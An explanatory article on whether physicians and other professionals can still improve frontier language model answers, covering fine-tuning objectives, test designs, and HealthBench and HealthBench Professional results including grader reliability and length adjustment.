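# Evidence that professionals can no longer improve on frontier model answers

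## Training on demonstrations, and three ways to test whether an expert can do better

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer requests in the way they want. For this further training, they often use demonstrations, which are answers people write for the purpose. If the request concerns medicine or law, a physician or lawyer may write the demonstration.

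A developer who pays a physician for a demonstration expects the physician to write a better answer than the model would. That expectation may no longer hold for frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given date. The claim that professionals can no longer improve on these models' answers rests on a few published tests in medicine, office work and writing. What the professional has to do differs between tests, and a result from one kind of test does not carry over to another.

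### How a model learns from a demonstration

A model that has had only the first stage of training does not reliably answer questions. In the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a model prompted with "What is the capital of France?" It may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because that extends the pattern. After supervised fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and answers, it replies that the capital is Paris.

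Supervised fine-tuning means training a model to raise the probability it gives to the text of the demonstrations. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T)$ for the expert's answer, cut into $T$ tokens. The model $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the expert's token number $t$, once it has the prompt and all the expert's earlier tokens. Multiplying these together, as in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), gives the probability that the model produces exactly the expert's answer:

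$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make that sum as large as possible. Programmers usually write the same thing as a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_T)$$

Suppose a patient asks whether it is all right to take ibuprofen with warfarin. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. The expert's demonstration is "Not without medical advice", and for simplicity each word counts as one token. Before training, the model gives "Not" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, then 0.5 to "without", 0.4 to "medical" and 0.9 to "advice". The product is 0.036, so the model would write this exact answer about once in 28 attempts, and the loss is 3.32. A training step changes the parameters slightly. If the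 four probabilities rise to 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the product becomes 0.108 and the loss falls to 2.23. The patient's question adds nothing to the loss because, as Lambert explains in the RLHF Book, developers mask the prompt's tokens so that the model learns only from the answer.

The four words affect the model by different amounts. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each token it could write next. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score of the expert's token is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token. At the start of the example, the size of this slope is 0.8 for "Not" and 0.1 for "advice". A demonstration therefore changes the model most at the words it was least likely to choose. The developer wants this when the expert chose such a word because they know something the model gets wrong, but the model learns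 an expert's slip just as strongly.

Because probabilities add up to 1, raising the probability of "Not" as the first word lowers the total probability of all other first words. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives an equivalent form of the objective, in which the target probability at each position is 1 for the token in the demonstration and 0 for every other token. The reply "Only if your doctor agrees" would serve the patient just as well, but at the first position "Only" has a target of 0, the same as a dangerous "Yes". Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had already pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and that it rewards the model for giving probability to every human demonstration, including poor ones.

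### Why the demonstrator has to be the better writer

Nothing in the loss measures how good an answer is. The developer supplies the quality by choosing who writes the demonstrations, and a short calculation shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose many experts answer the same prompt, and let $p_E(y \mid x)$ be the share of them who would give answer $y$. The average loss over their demonstrations is smallest when the model gives each answer exactly the probability with which the experts give it. Now let $s(x,y)$ be any score for the quality of an answer. For a model that has reached the minimum,

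$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(x,y) = \sum_y p_E(y \mid x)\, s(x,y)$$

so the model's average score equals the experts' average score. If the experts average 8 points out of 10 and the model began at 6, training pulls it up towards 8. If the experts average 5, the same procedure, working perfectly, pulls it down towards 5.

Researchers in imitation learning, the wider field in which a program learns a task from an expert's recorded behaviour, have met the same limit with robots and simulated games. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), that an imitator is generally not meant to outperform its expert, although they list exceptions that add a mechanism for refining what the imitator has learned. In a separate paper on such a mechanism, *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*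 (2025), they describe a performance ceiling, which means that an imitator cannot surpass its expert without a reward or some other correcting signal. They add that most of the literature assumes the expert is optimal or close to it.

The calculation gives the direction in which the objective pushes the model, but in practice developers make small adjustments on a limited number of examples and stop long before the model reproduces its demonstrators. A demonstration that is worse overall than the model's own answer may still teach it something, such as a format or a missing fact. But a developer who wants to improve the model's answers by imitation alone needs demonstrators who write better answers than the model does.

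It was easy to accept that people could write better answers than the models behind the earliest assistants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started with a version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet, and had contractors write demonstrations of how it should respond. The contractors did not need rare expertise to improve on a model that might respond to a question with more questions.

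### Judging answers instead of writing them

Reinforcement learning needs no written answer. The model produces its own answers to a prompt, someone or something gives each of them a reward, and training raises the probability of the answers that earned more. With $r(x,y)$ for the reward, the quantity to maximise is the average reward of the model's own output:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

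*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the objectives of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closely resemble each other. Both methods adjust the model along the gradient of the log-probability of an answer. In supervised fine-tuning the expert writes that answer and it always counts in full, while in reinforcement learning the model writes it and it counts in proportion to its reward. If the model answers the warfarin question eight times, reinforcement learning needs only a pharmacist's marks on those answers.

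The judge can be a person, a program that checks a result, or a grader model. A grader model is a language model that decides which criteria an answer meets or which of two answers is better. It often works from a rubric, a list of criteria for one task with points for meeting each and penalties for faults. People can also judge a sample of the answers and leave the rest to a machine. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, had their contractors rank its outputs, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used the second model's predictions as the reward.

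Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a non-human body. A person who could never steer the robot by hand can still watch two clips, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where finding the solution takes many attempts but checking a finished grid is trivial. Medical advice is harder to check. A judge who does not notice a wrong dose will reward it, so reinforcement learning still requires expertise, but for judging answers rather than writing them. A professional who writes worse answers than the model may therefore still be able to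 help improve it, if they can tell good answers from bad ones.

### The three tests

In an unaided comparison, an expert working without AI and a model working alone answer the same request, and researchers grade both answers on the same scale. The result shows who writes the better answer under the test's conditions, including how much time the expert had and what they could look up. Experts who write demonstrations in the ordinary way also start from scratch, so this is the natural test of whether their demonstrations are better than what the model already produces.

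In a revision test, the expert sees the model's answer and then writes their own version, and the researchers score both. The expert may change a single number or replace the whole text. For request $i$, the difference in scores is $s(e_i) - s(m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the model's answer and $e_i$ is the expert's version. If the scorer is consistent, an expert who returns the answer unchanged gets a difference of zero, and a negative difference means that the changes lost more points than they gained. To gain points, the expert has to find a fault and repair it without damaging the sound parts of the answer, and the scorer has to notice the repair.

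In a blind pairwise comparison, a judge ranks two pieces of work without knowing which one a person made. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited judges from the occupation each task came from. Each judge received the original request with its reference files and ranked the unlabelled pieces of work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a grader model instead of a human judge, and balanced the positions of the two candidates so that neither gained from appearing first. The professional whose work is compared normally hasn't seen the model's version, so the test resembles an unaided comparison, but with a ranking instead of a score.

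Researchers usually report such rankings as wins or ties, the share of comparisons in which the judge finds the model's work better than or as good as the professional's. This figure is easy to misread because it can reach 50% even when the professionals win more often than the model. If the model wins 30 comparisons in 100, ties 20 and loses 50, its share of wins or ties is 50%. Rankings also omit the size of the difference, so a loss over an untidy page counts the same as a loss over a ruinous error. The blinding is imperfect too. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left style and content alone, and they acknowledge that judges may have guessed where some of the work came from.

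### A case in which the tests disagree

Suppose a patient on warfarin has sprained an ankle and asks what to take for the pain. The model writes a full answer with one serious mistake: it allows six grams of paracetamol a day, when the usual limit for an adult is four. A physician working alone and in a hurry writes two correct sentences, one against ibuprofen and one in favour of paracetamol. Later the same physician sees the model's answer, corrects the dose and leaves everything else as it was. An invented rubric gives these scores:

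| Criterion | Points | Model | Physician alone | Physician's revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests paracetamol | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lists signs of bleeding | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Advises rest and ice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a dose above the limit | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 5 | 10 |

The physician loses the unaided comparison by one point but improves the model's answer by four points in the revision test. In a blind pairwise comparison between the model's answer and the physician's two sentences, a judge who notices the dose will probably prefer the physician's short, safe answer, while one who misses it will probably prefer the model's fuller one.

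With the same knowledge, a physician writing alone has to remember everything worth including, while one given the model's answer only has to catch what is wrong. But a physician who writes an excellent answer alone may trust a fluent answer from the model and miss an error in it. So neither an unaided score nor a ranking settles whether professionals can improve a model's answer. Of the three tests, only the revision test addresses that question directly.

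The physician's two texts would also make very different demonstrations. The short answer would teach the model to leave out the signs of bleeding. The revision consists mostly of words the model was already likely to write, so much of the training update would come from the corrected dose.

Even a revision test doesn't show which answers improved if the researchers report only an average. Suppose the physician revises ten of the model's answers. Nine were already complete, and in each of these the physician cuts a sentence that earned a point under the rubric. The tenth is the warfarin answer, where the correction adds four points. The average change is minus half a point, and the researchers would correctly report that the physician's revisions lowered the mean score. To find the one revision that removed a dangerous dose, they would need a separate score for each answer, and a scorer reliable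 enough to detect a real difference on a single answer. A developer with such scores could train on that revision and discard the other nine.

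## Physicians revising model answers in HealthBench, 2025

OpenAI tested whether physicians could improve model answers for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that it published in May 2025. Physicians improved the answers of September 2024 models but not those of April 2025 models. This result depends heavily on how OpenAI scored the answers.

### Conversations, criteria and points

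HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between a user and a chat model. Each ends with a user message, and the model's task is to give the best possible response to it, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on the benchmark, which spans 26 medical specialties and 49 languages.

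According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced the conversations through synthetic generation and human adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail, and selected them for difficulty. They are not records of consultations. Digital Health Insights' *OpenAI creates HealthBench, a tool to evaluate healthcare AI chat models* (2025) describes one in which a person has found an older neighbour unresponsive on the ground and asks what to do, and another in which a physician asks how to monitor a patient who has just started a new medicine.

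Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and together the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, depending on how much the physicians thought it mattered. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,611 of the questions to test the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. The rubrics for those questions had a median of 12 criteria. In two criteria that the paper quotes, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

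OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 does the grading. It takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to conversation $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_{ij}$ be the criterion's points. The score, which *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out in full, is the points earned divided by the positive points available:

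$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j z_{ij}\, w_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij},\, 0)}$$

An answer with enough faults can score below zero. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

### A harmful answer that outscores a safe one

Suppose a person who has had a cold for three days asks whether to take antibiotics left over from last year. An invented rubric gives 10 points for advising against the antibiotics, 7 for listing symptoms that mean the person should see a doctor, and 5 for suggesting ways to feel better. It subtracts 8 for recommending a decongestant without warning that it can raise blood pressure. The positive points add up to 22.

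A physician replies in one correct sentence that antibiotics will not help and the person should not take them. That reply earns 10 of the 22 points, a score of 0.45. A model writes four paragraphs that meet all three positive criteria but also recommend the decongestant without the warning. Its answer earns 22 points and loses 8, for a score of 14/22, or 0.64. The potentially harmful answer therefore scores higher than the one with no errors. Even the largest penalty a single criterion can carry, 10 points, would leave the model's answer ahead by 12 points to 10.

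This doesn't mean that the grader rewards length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared six sets of model-written answers under six model judges. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But the three sets averaging about 520 characters scored no better overall than the three averaging about 230, and one of the short sets beat a long one by 0.055. The judges gave points for the criteria an answer covered, and answers that covered more criteria were usually longer than others to the same question. A HealthBench rubric can also reward concise advice. Digital Health Insights reports that the answer about the unresponsive neighbour scored 77% partly because it began by clearly and concisely advising the user to call the emergency services.

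A physician's brief answer can score well if it covers most of the rubric, but that is hard with a dozen criteria to meet. Google's summaries averaged 283 words and earned 38.2% of the available points. Agnoli and colleagues attribute 89% of the points the summaries lost on accuracy to missing content and 11% to stated errors. The correlation between length and score was only 0.14, though they acknowledge that the rubrics suit slightly longer answers and may have disadvantaged the summaries. *MDIA* (2026) found that answers under 2,000 characters scored worst even on OpenAI's 2026 successor benchmark, which deducts points for length.

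### What changed between the 2024 and 2025 models

Some physicians wrote answers without AI, and others edited and added to answers from models. The Decoder reports that physicians could improve the September 2024 models' answers by editing them, and that the answers physicians wrote unaided scored lowest. Digital Health Insights reports that "physician-written responses" outperformed those of the 2024 models. The two accounts are compatible if that phrase refers to the edited answers.

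With the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the physicians lost that advantage. Digital Health Insights reports that their answers were no longer significantly better than the models' own. That wording leaves room for a small improvement that the test failed to detect, and for a mixture of good and bad revisions that cancelled out. The cold example shows how easily they could, since a physician might change the model's long answer in several reasonable ways:

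| Physician's change to the long answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0.64 |
| Removes the decongestant | 22 | 1.00 |
| Removes the decongestant and the advice on feeling better | 17 | 0.77 |
| Removes only the advice on feeling better | 9 | 0.41 |
| Cuts everything except the advice against antibiotics | 10 | 0.45 |

A physician who shortens a four-paragraph answer for someone with a cold because it seems too long will lose points, unless the cuts include the decongestant.

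The newer answers were still imperfect, even though the physicians failed to improve them. The Decoder reports that o3 scored 0.60 on the whole benchmark, which leaves two-fifths of the available points unearned. OpenAI wrote that its best models still had substantial room for improvement, particularly in asking for missing context and in their worst answers. If those answers lose points mostly through omissions, as Google's summaries did, physicians will not recover many of those points by checking every sentence, because they have to think of something that neither the model nor the user has mentioned.

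Brevity does not easily explain the result either. Short answers can explain a low score when physicians write unaided, but a physician who revises the model's answer starts with all of its points and loses them only by deleting or damaging them. For brevity to lower the revisions' scores too, the physicians would have had to cut a good deal of sound material.

### An unfamiliar kind of writing

OpenAI pointed out that the comparison has a weakness, because physicians do not normally answer medical questions by writing chat replies. They talk to patients, ask follow-up questions and examine them. Writing a reply to a stranger's message uses only some of their skills, and trials in which doctors use a chatbot to diagnose or treat patients test others.

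Practice at writing answers that satisfy a rubric can matter separately from medical knowledge. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, cites an experiment called ConRub-Med in which researchers trained the model Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning with rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations from the benchmark, rose from 9.46 to 33.17, but its score on MedXpertQA Text, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, fell from 22.41 to 17.55. A physician may know the medicine well and still have little practice at writing a reply that covers a dozen criteria.

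The objection is much weaker against the comparison between 2024 and 2025. Writing chat replies was just as unfamiliar to the physicians who improved the September 2024 answers, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why the improvement disappeared. Better models can explain it, because when an older model's answer leaves out half of what matters, even an editor who has never written a chat reply has plenty to add.

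The objection matters even less for training, because developers who commission demonstrations ask physicians to write replies to users' messages. If physicians write worse chat replies than the model because their profession never taught them how, their demonstrations will still be worse than the model's answers.

### How far the grader agrees with physicians

GPT-4.1, which supplied some of the answers in the test, also graded them. To check it as a grader, OpenAI compared its verdicts with those of physicians, using a measure called macro-F1. Take one of the two possible verdicts, "met" or "not met". Let $TP$ be the number of cases in which the grader and the physician both give that verdict, $FP$ the number in which only the grader does and $FN$ the number in which only the physician does. Then

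$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1^{\text{met}} + F_1^{\text{not met}}\right)$$

A macro-F1 of 1 means perfect agreement. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that because macro-F1 weights the two verdicts equally, it is less sensitive than plain agreement to one verdict being far more common than the other. In OpenAI's validation data, 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

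OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Agnoli and colleagues later got 0.707 on 3,000 examples from the same data, while physicians measured against one another scored 0.681. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another.

That is a modest standard, because physicians often disagree about these answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed all 60,896 physician verdicts in the validation data and found that physicians were split in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and 81.8% remains specific to the case. Disagreement was rare for clearly good answers and common for borderline ones.

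Suppose, as an invented example, that physicians mark 77 of 100 criteria as met and 23 as not met, and the grader agrees on 66 of the 77 and 13 of the 23. Its macro-F1 is then 0.71, but it gives credit for 86% of the items that are present and 43% of the items that are missing. If a physician adds a missing item worth 7 points, the chance of credit rises from 43% to 86%, so the average gain is about 3 points instead of 7. Some of the grader's apparent mistakes will be cases on which physicians disagree. Even so, a grader this noisy understates real improvements and could miss a small one. The physicians' improvement on the 2024 answers was evidently large enough to detect.

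The validation also covers a narrower range of criteria than the test. OpenAI's data cover 34 criteria that recur in many conversations and were chosen because several physicians had agreed on them. In Agnoli and colleagues' sample, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. Google's summaries met 91% of the shared criteria on accuracy and completeness but only 43% of the specific ones, so the specific criteria are considerably harder to meet. Agnoli and colleagues also describe the validation answers as responses from models, and agreement on those does not establish that GPT-4.1 grades a physician's prose equally well.

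Even a perfect grader would depend on the rubric. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench because physicians wrote and weighted its criteria by hand, without a transparent reason for ranking one above another or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. A physician who revises an answer to follow a clinical guideline gains no points if the rubric rewards something else.

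### The charge of circularity

OpenAI built HealthBench, chose one of its own models as the grader and reported that its latest models had outperformed physicians. In *Nature Medicine*'s *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected to a similar arrangement in a study by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, who compared general models with specialised clinical AI tools. They had used HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as the only grader, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the top performers. The reviewer called this an "unavoidable epistemic circularity", which could favour models trained towards the same style of answer even if they had never seen the test.

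*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how much models overrate their own HealthBench answers. Twelve models graded one another's answers, and the study compared each grader with a majority vote of five large models. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by more than 4 points out of 100 and the small model Gemma 3 4B by almost 11, while the Llama models showed no such bias. GPT-4.1 was not one of the twelve, so its bias could be larger or smaller.

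This bias partly cancels out in a revision test, because the physician's version keeps much of the model's text, and a grader that scores that text too highly will raise both scores. The bias does not cancel where the physician corrects a fault. Pombal and colleagues found that it is stronger on criteria that carry penalties. In the cold example, if the grader misses the decongestant, the model's answer already scores 22 out of 22, and the physician gains no points by removing the dangerous advice.

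Favouritism towards OpenAI's models is a poor explanation for the rise in scores between 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from August 2024, scored 0.32 according to The Decoder, while xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reached 0.54 and 0.52. A grader biased towards its own developer's models should have helped GPT-4o against both. The grader might still prefer the style that recent models share to physicians' style, and comparisons among models can't rule that out.

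Vishwanath and colleagues responded to the reviewer by replacing GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three models from different developers. They also had 12 physicians rate answers to 100 real questions from clinicians, without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, while the two clinical tools averaged 3.24 and 3.17. This order matched the one from the automated grading. The reviewer still saw "residual circularity" in the HealthBench results and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence. Those ratings compared AI systems with one another and included no answers from physicians.

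OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) later compared models with physicians without using a model as the judge. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers from physicians and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. Although OpenAI ran the study itself, the results make it hard to attribute the models' lead over unaided physicians to a grading model's preferences. The study doesn't check the 2025 revisions, because its physicians wrote from scratch, so the evidence for those is still GPT-4.1's grading.

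## Specialists with unlimited time in HealthBench Professional, 2026

The physicians in OpenAI's 2025 test wrote chat replies, which is not their usual work. In April 2026 OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of conversations in which clinicians ask a model for help with their own cases, paperwork and reading. OpenAI gave each task to a physician in a matching specialty and set no time limit. These physicians averaged 43.7 points out of 100, and OpenAI's best system averaged 59.0.

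### How OpenAI chose the cases

OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide deck for clinicians, reviews the paper by Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues that introduced the benchmark. For each case, one physician created the conversation, wrote the rubric and gave a rating from 1 to 7. A separate review checked the case for realism and difficulty, and a final adjudication resolved ambiguities. At least three physicians worked on each case. In all, 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed, and OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 candidate cases.

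*MDIA*, a paper in which the company TietAI tests its own medical system on the benchmark, breaks down the 525 cases. Clinicians want a consultation about diagnosis or treatment in 236, help with writing and documentation in 142, and help with medical research in 147. The physicians were using the model in good faith for routine work in 334 cases and trying to make it fail in the other 191.

OpenAI also favoured hard cases, which appear about 3.5 times as often in the benchmark as among the candidates. The ratings measure difficulty for OpenAI's own frontier models, so this selection should put those models at a disadvantage. In an invented example, a model and a group of physicians both average 66 points over all the candidates. A tenth of the candidates are hard for the model. It scores 30 on these, while the physicians, who have different weaknesses, score 48. On the rest, the model scores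 70 and the physicians 68. If the hard cases make up 35% of the benchmark, the model's average falls to 56 and the physicians' to 61, which gives the physicians a five-point lead even though the two are equally good over all the candidates.

The selection favours the model on the easier cases, because the model had already handled them well. In the example, it leads on those cases by two points. The real gap was much larger on typical good-faith cases, where OpenMFM reports 55.7 points for physicians and 69.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI launched alongside the benchmark.

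The two did not differ significantly on difficult good-faith cases (p = 0.60). The counts in *MDIA* imply at least 78 such cases. TietAI estimates a standard error of 2.3 points for its own system over all 525 cases, which would be about 6 points over 78. With so few cases, OpenAI could easily have missed a difference of several points in either direction.

### The physicians' answers and the launch scores

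The physicians could use the internet and standard medical databases but no AI. OpenMFM calls their answers a "true human upper bound", which is too strong, because physicians with no time limit may still write quickly, and several specialists conferring might do better than one. Working without AI is also no longer typical. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, 72% of US doctors said they used AI in clinical practice.

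The Decoder also lists the launch scores. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, scored 46.2 and 45.9. Among other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and Grok 4.20 scored 36.1. The physicians scored 43.7, which put them seventh of eight.

Most of these differences are small. OpenMFM reports a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the 15.3-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians over the physicians. Under the usual normal approximation, that lead is about 6.3 standard errors, so one standard error is about 2.4 points. If a similar error applies to the other comparisons, GPT-5.4 on its own was 1.8 standard errors ahead of the physicians, just short of the conventional significance threshold of about two. Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with them. In April 2026, then, only ChatGPT for Clinicians,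 a product built for clinical work, was clearly ahead of the physicians.

The benchmark over-represents hard and adversarial cases, and an answer can lose points for leaving things out, so a score of 59 does not mean that 41% of the answers were wrong. Before launch, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, and according to OpenAI's Karan Singhal, they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate.

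### Where ChatGPT for Clinicians gained its lead

OpenMFM breaks the scores down by what the clinician wanted:

| Use case | Cases | Physicians | GPT-5.4 alone | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 236 | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 142 | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 147 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

When categories are weighted by their number of cases, writing and documentation accounts for 8.7 points of the product's lead over the physicians, although it makes up little more than a quarter of the benchmark. Consultation accounts for 3.7 points and research for 3.0. GPT-5.4 on its own led the physicians mainly in consultation, and its lead in the other two categories was under three points.

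Physicians routinely write notes, summaries and patient messages, so unfamiliarity does not easily explain why they did worst on these tasks. GPT-5.4 alone did almost as badly, which suggests that the rubrics require something beyond competent drafting. They may require the writer to question the request. *MDIA* gives the example of a request to translate patient instructions that recommend loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Loperamide is unsafe when diarrhoea comes with a fever, so a faithful translation without a warning passes on dangerous advice. TietAI added a check for such conflicts to its system and credits the check with a gain of 2.2 points on the whole benchmark and 5.0 on the adversarial cases.

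A specialist who knows about loperamide may still translate the text as asked and lose the points. That would be a real fault in a finished document, but it would not show a lack of medical knowledge, and a brief instruction to look for unsafe content might have prevented many such faults.

Unlike GPT-5.4 alone, ChatGPT for Clinicians also searches peer-reviewed literature and offers reusable workflows for documents such as referral letters. In 355 cases where three doctors had each specified the correct sources, it cited those sources more often than the physicians did. But The Decoder points out that nobody can tell how much of ChatGPT for Clinicians' 11-point advantage over GPT-5.4 comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. The good-faith conversations came from physicians using ChatGPT for Clinicians, so OpenAI could have learned from them what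 its own rubrics would reward.

### The adjustment for length

To offset the advantage of longer answers, OpenAI adjusts the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) sets out the rule. For an answer of $L$ characters with an unadjusted score $s$,

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - 1.47 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

An answer of 3,500 characters that earns 65 points loses 3 × 1.47 = 4.41 of them and ends at 60.6. Below 2,000 characters the adjustment becomes a bonus, so an answer of 500 characters that earns 65 points ends at 69.4. The system card gives both scores for five models:

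| Model | Mean length in characters | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |

GPT-5.1 loses more than eight points because its answers are so long, which puts it below the physicians' 43.7. Assuming that OpenAI adjusted the physicians' score in the same way, their unadjusted score was at least 37.8, because even the shortest answer gains less than 5.9 points. If their answers averaged 1,000 characters, for instance, they scored 40.8 before a bonus of 2.9. The adjustment therefore only partly offsets the disadvantage of a brief answer. A physician whose two sentences cover a third of the rubric gains a few points but still scores far below a model that covers two-thirds.

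OpenAI estimated the rate by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how much their scores rose with length. OpenMFM reports that moving from low to medium verbosity added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points before adjustment. The rule deducts 3.8 points for that many characters, so a model gains almost nothing by writing more.

Shortening an answer can also remove content that earns points. TietAI instructed its system to drop filler but keep all clinical content, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. The length adjustment alone should have raised the score by 4.7 points, but the score rose by only 1.1, from 61.7 to 62.7. The shorter answers must therefore have lost about 3.6 points before adjustment.

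### Later models and other testers

By September 2026 the physicians' score was well below those of the leading general models. A table in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives length-adjusted scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lowest of these is 8.4 points above the physicians' score, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than ChatGPT for Clinicians did in April. The table shows each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, and more effort can raise scores considerably. OpenMFM reports that raising GPT-5.4 from low to the highest effort added between 5.6 and 7.3 points.

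OpenAI published the cases, so others can run the test. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested 22 models with eight answers per case, using OpenAI's scoring rules and GPT-5.4 as the grader. It sorts the cases into five kinds of healthcare work, and GPT-6 Astra's lowest score in any of them is 61.4. The model's overall score is an average over all the cases and cannot be lower than that, so it is at most two points below OpenAI's figure. Claude Fable 5.1's lowest score is 55.5, which is 2.6 points below OpenAI's overall figure for that model. The models' scores therefore do not depend on OpenAI having run the test, although they still depend on its rubrics and its grader. *InclusionMed* did not check the physicians' score because it tested only models.

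The claim that models write better answers than specialists does not extend to every recent model near the top of a ranking. Qwen3.8 Max ranks ninth of the 22 models across the five benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, but it scored below the physicians' overall average of 43.7 in all six named specialties. In psychiatry it scored 23.0, while GPT-6 Astra scored 70.2. The physicians' average covers every specialty, so it can't be used to compare psychiatrists with either model.

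Testers can also get different scores for the same model because of choices that have little to do with medicine. When Claude Fable 5.1's provider blocked a request, OpenAI used an answer from Claude Opus 5. *InclusionMed* retried up to ten times and then counted a failure. If a provider blocked 5% of requests and the missing answers would have averaged 60 points, counting them as failures would lower the score by three points.

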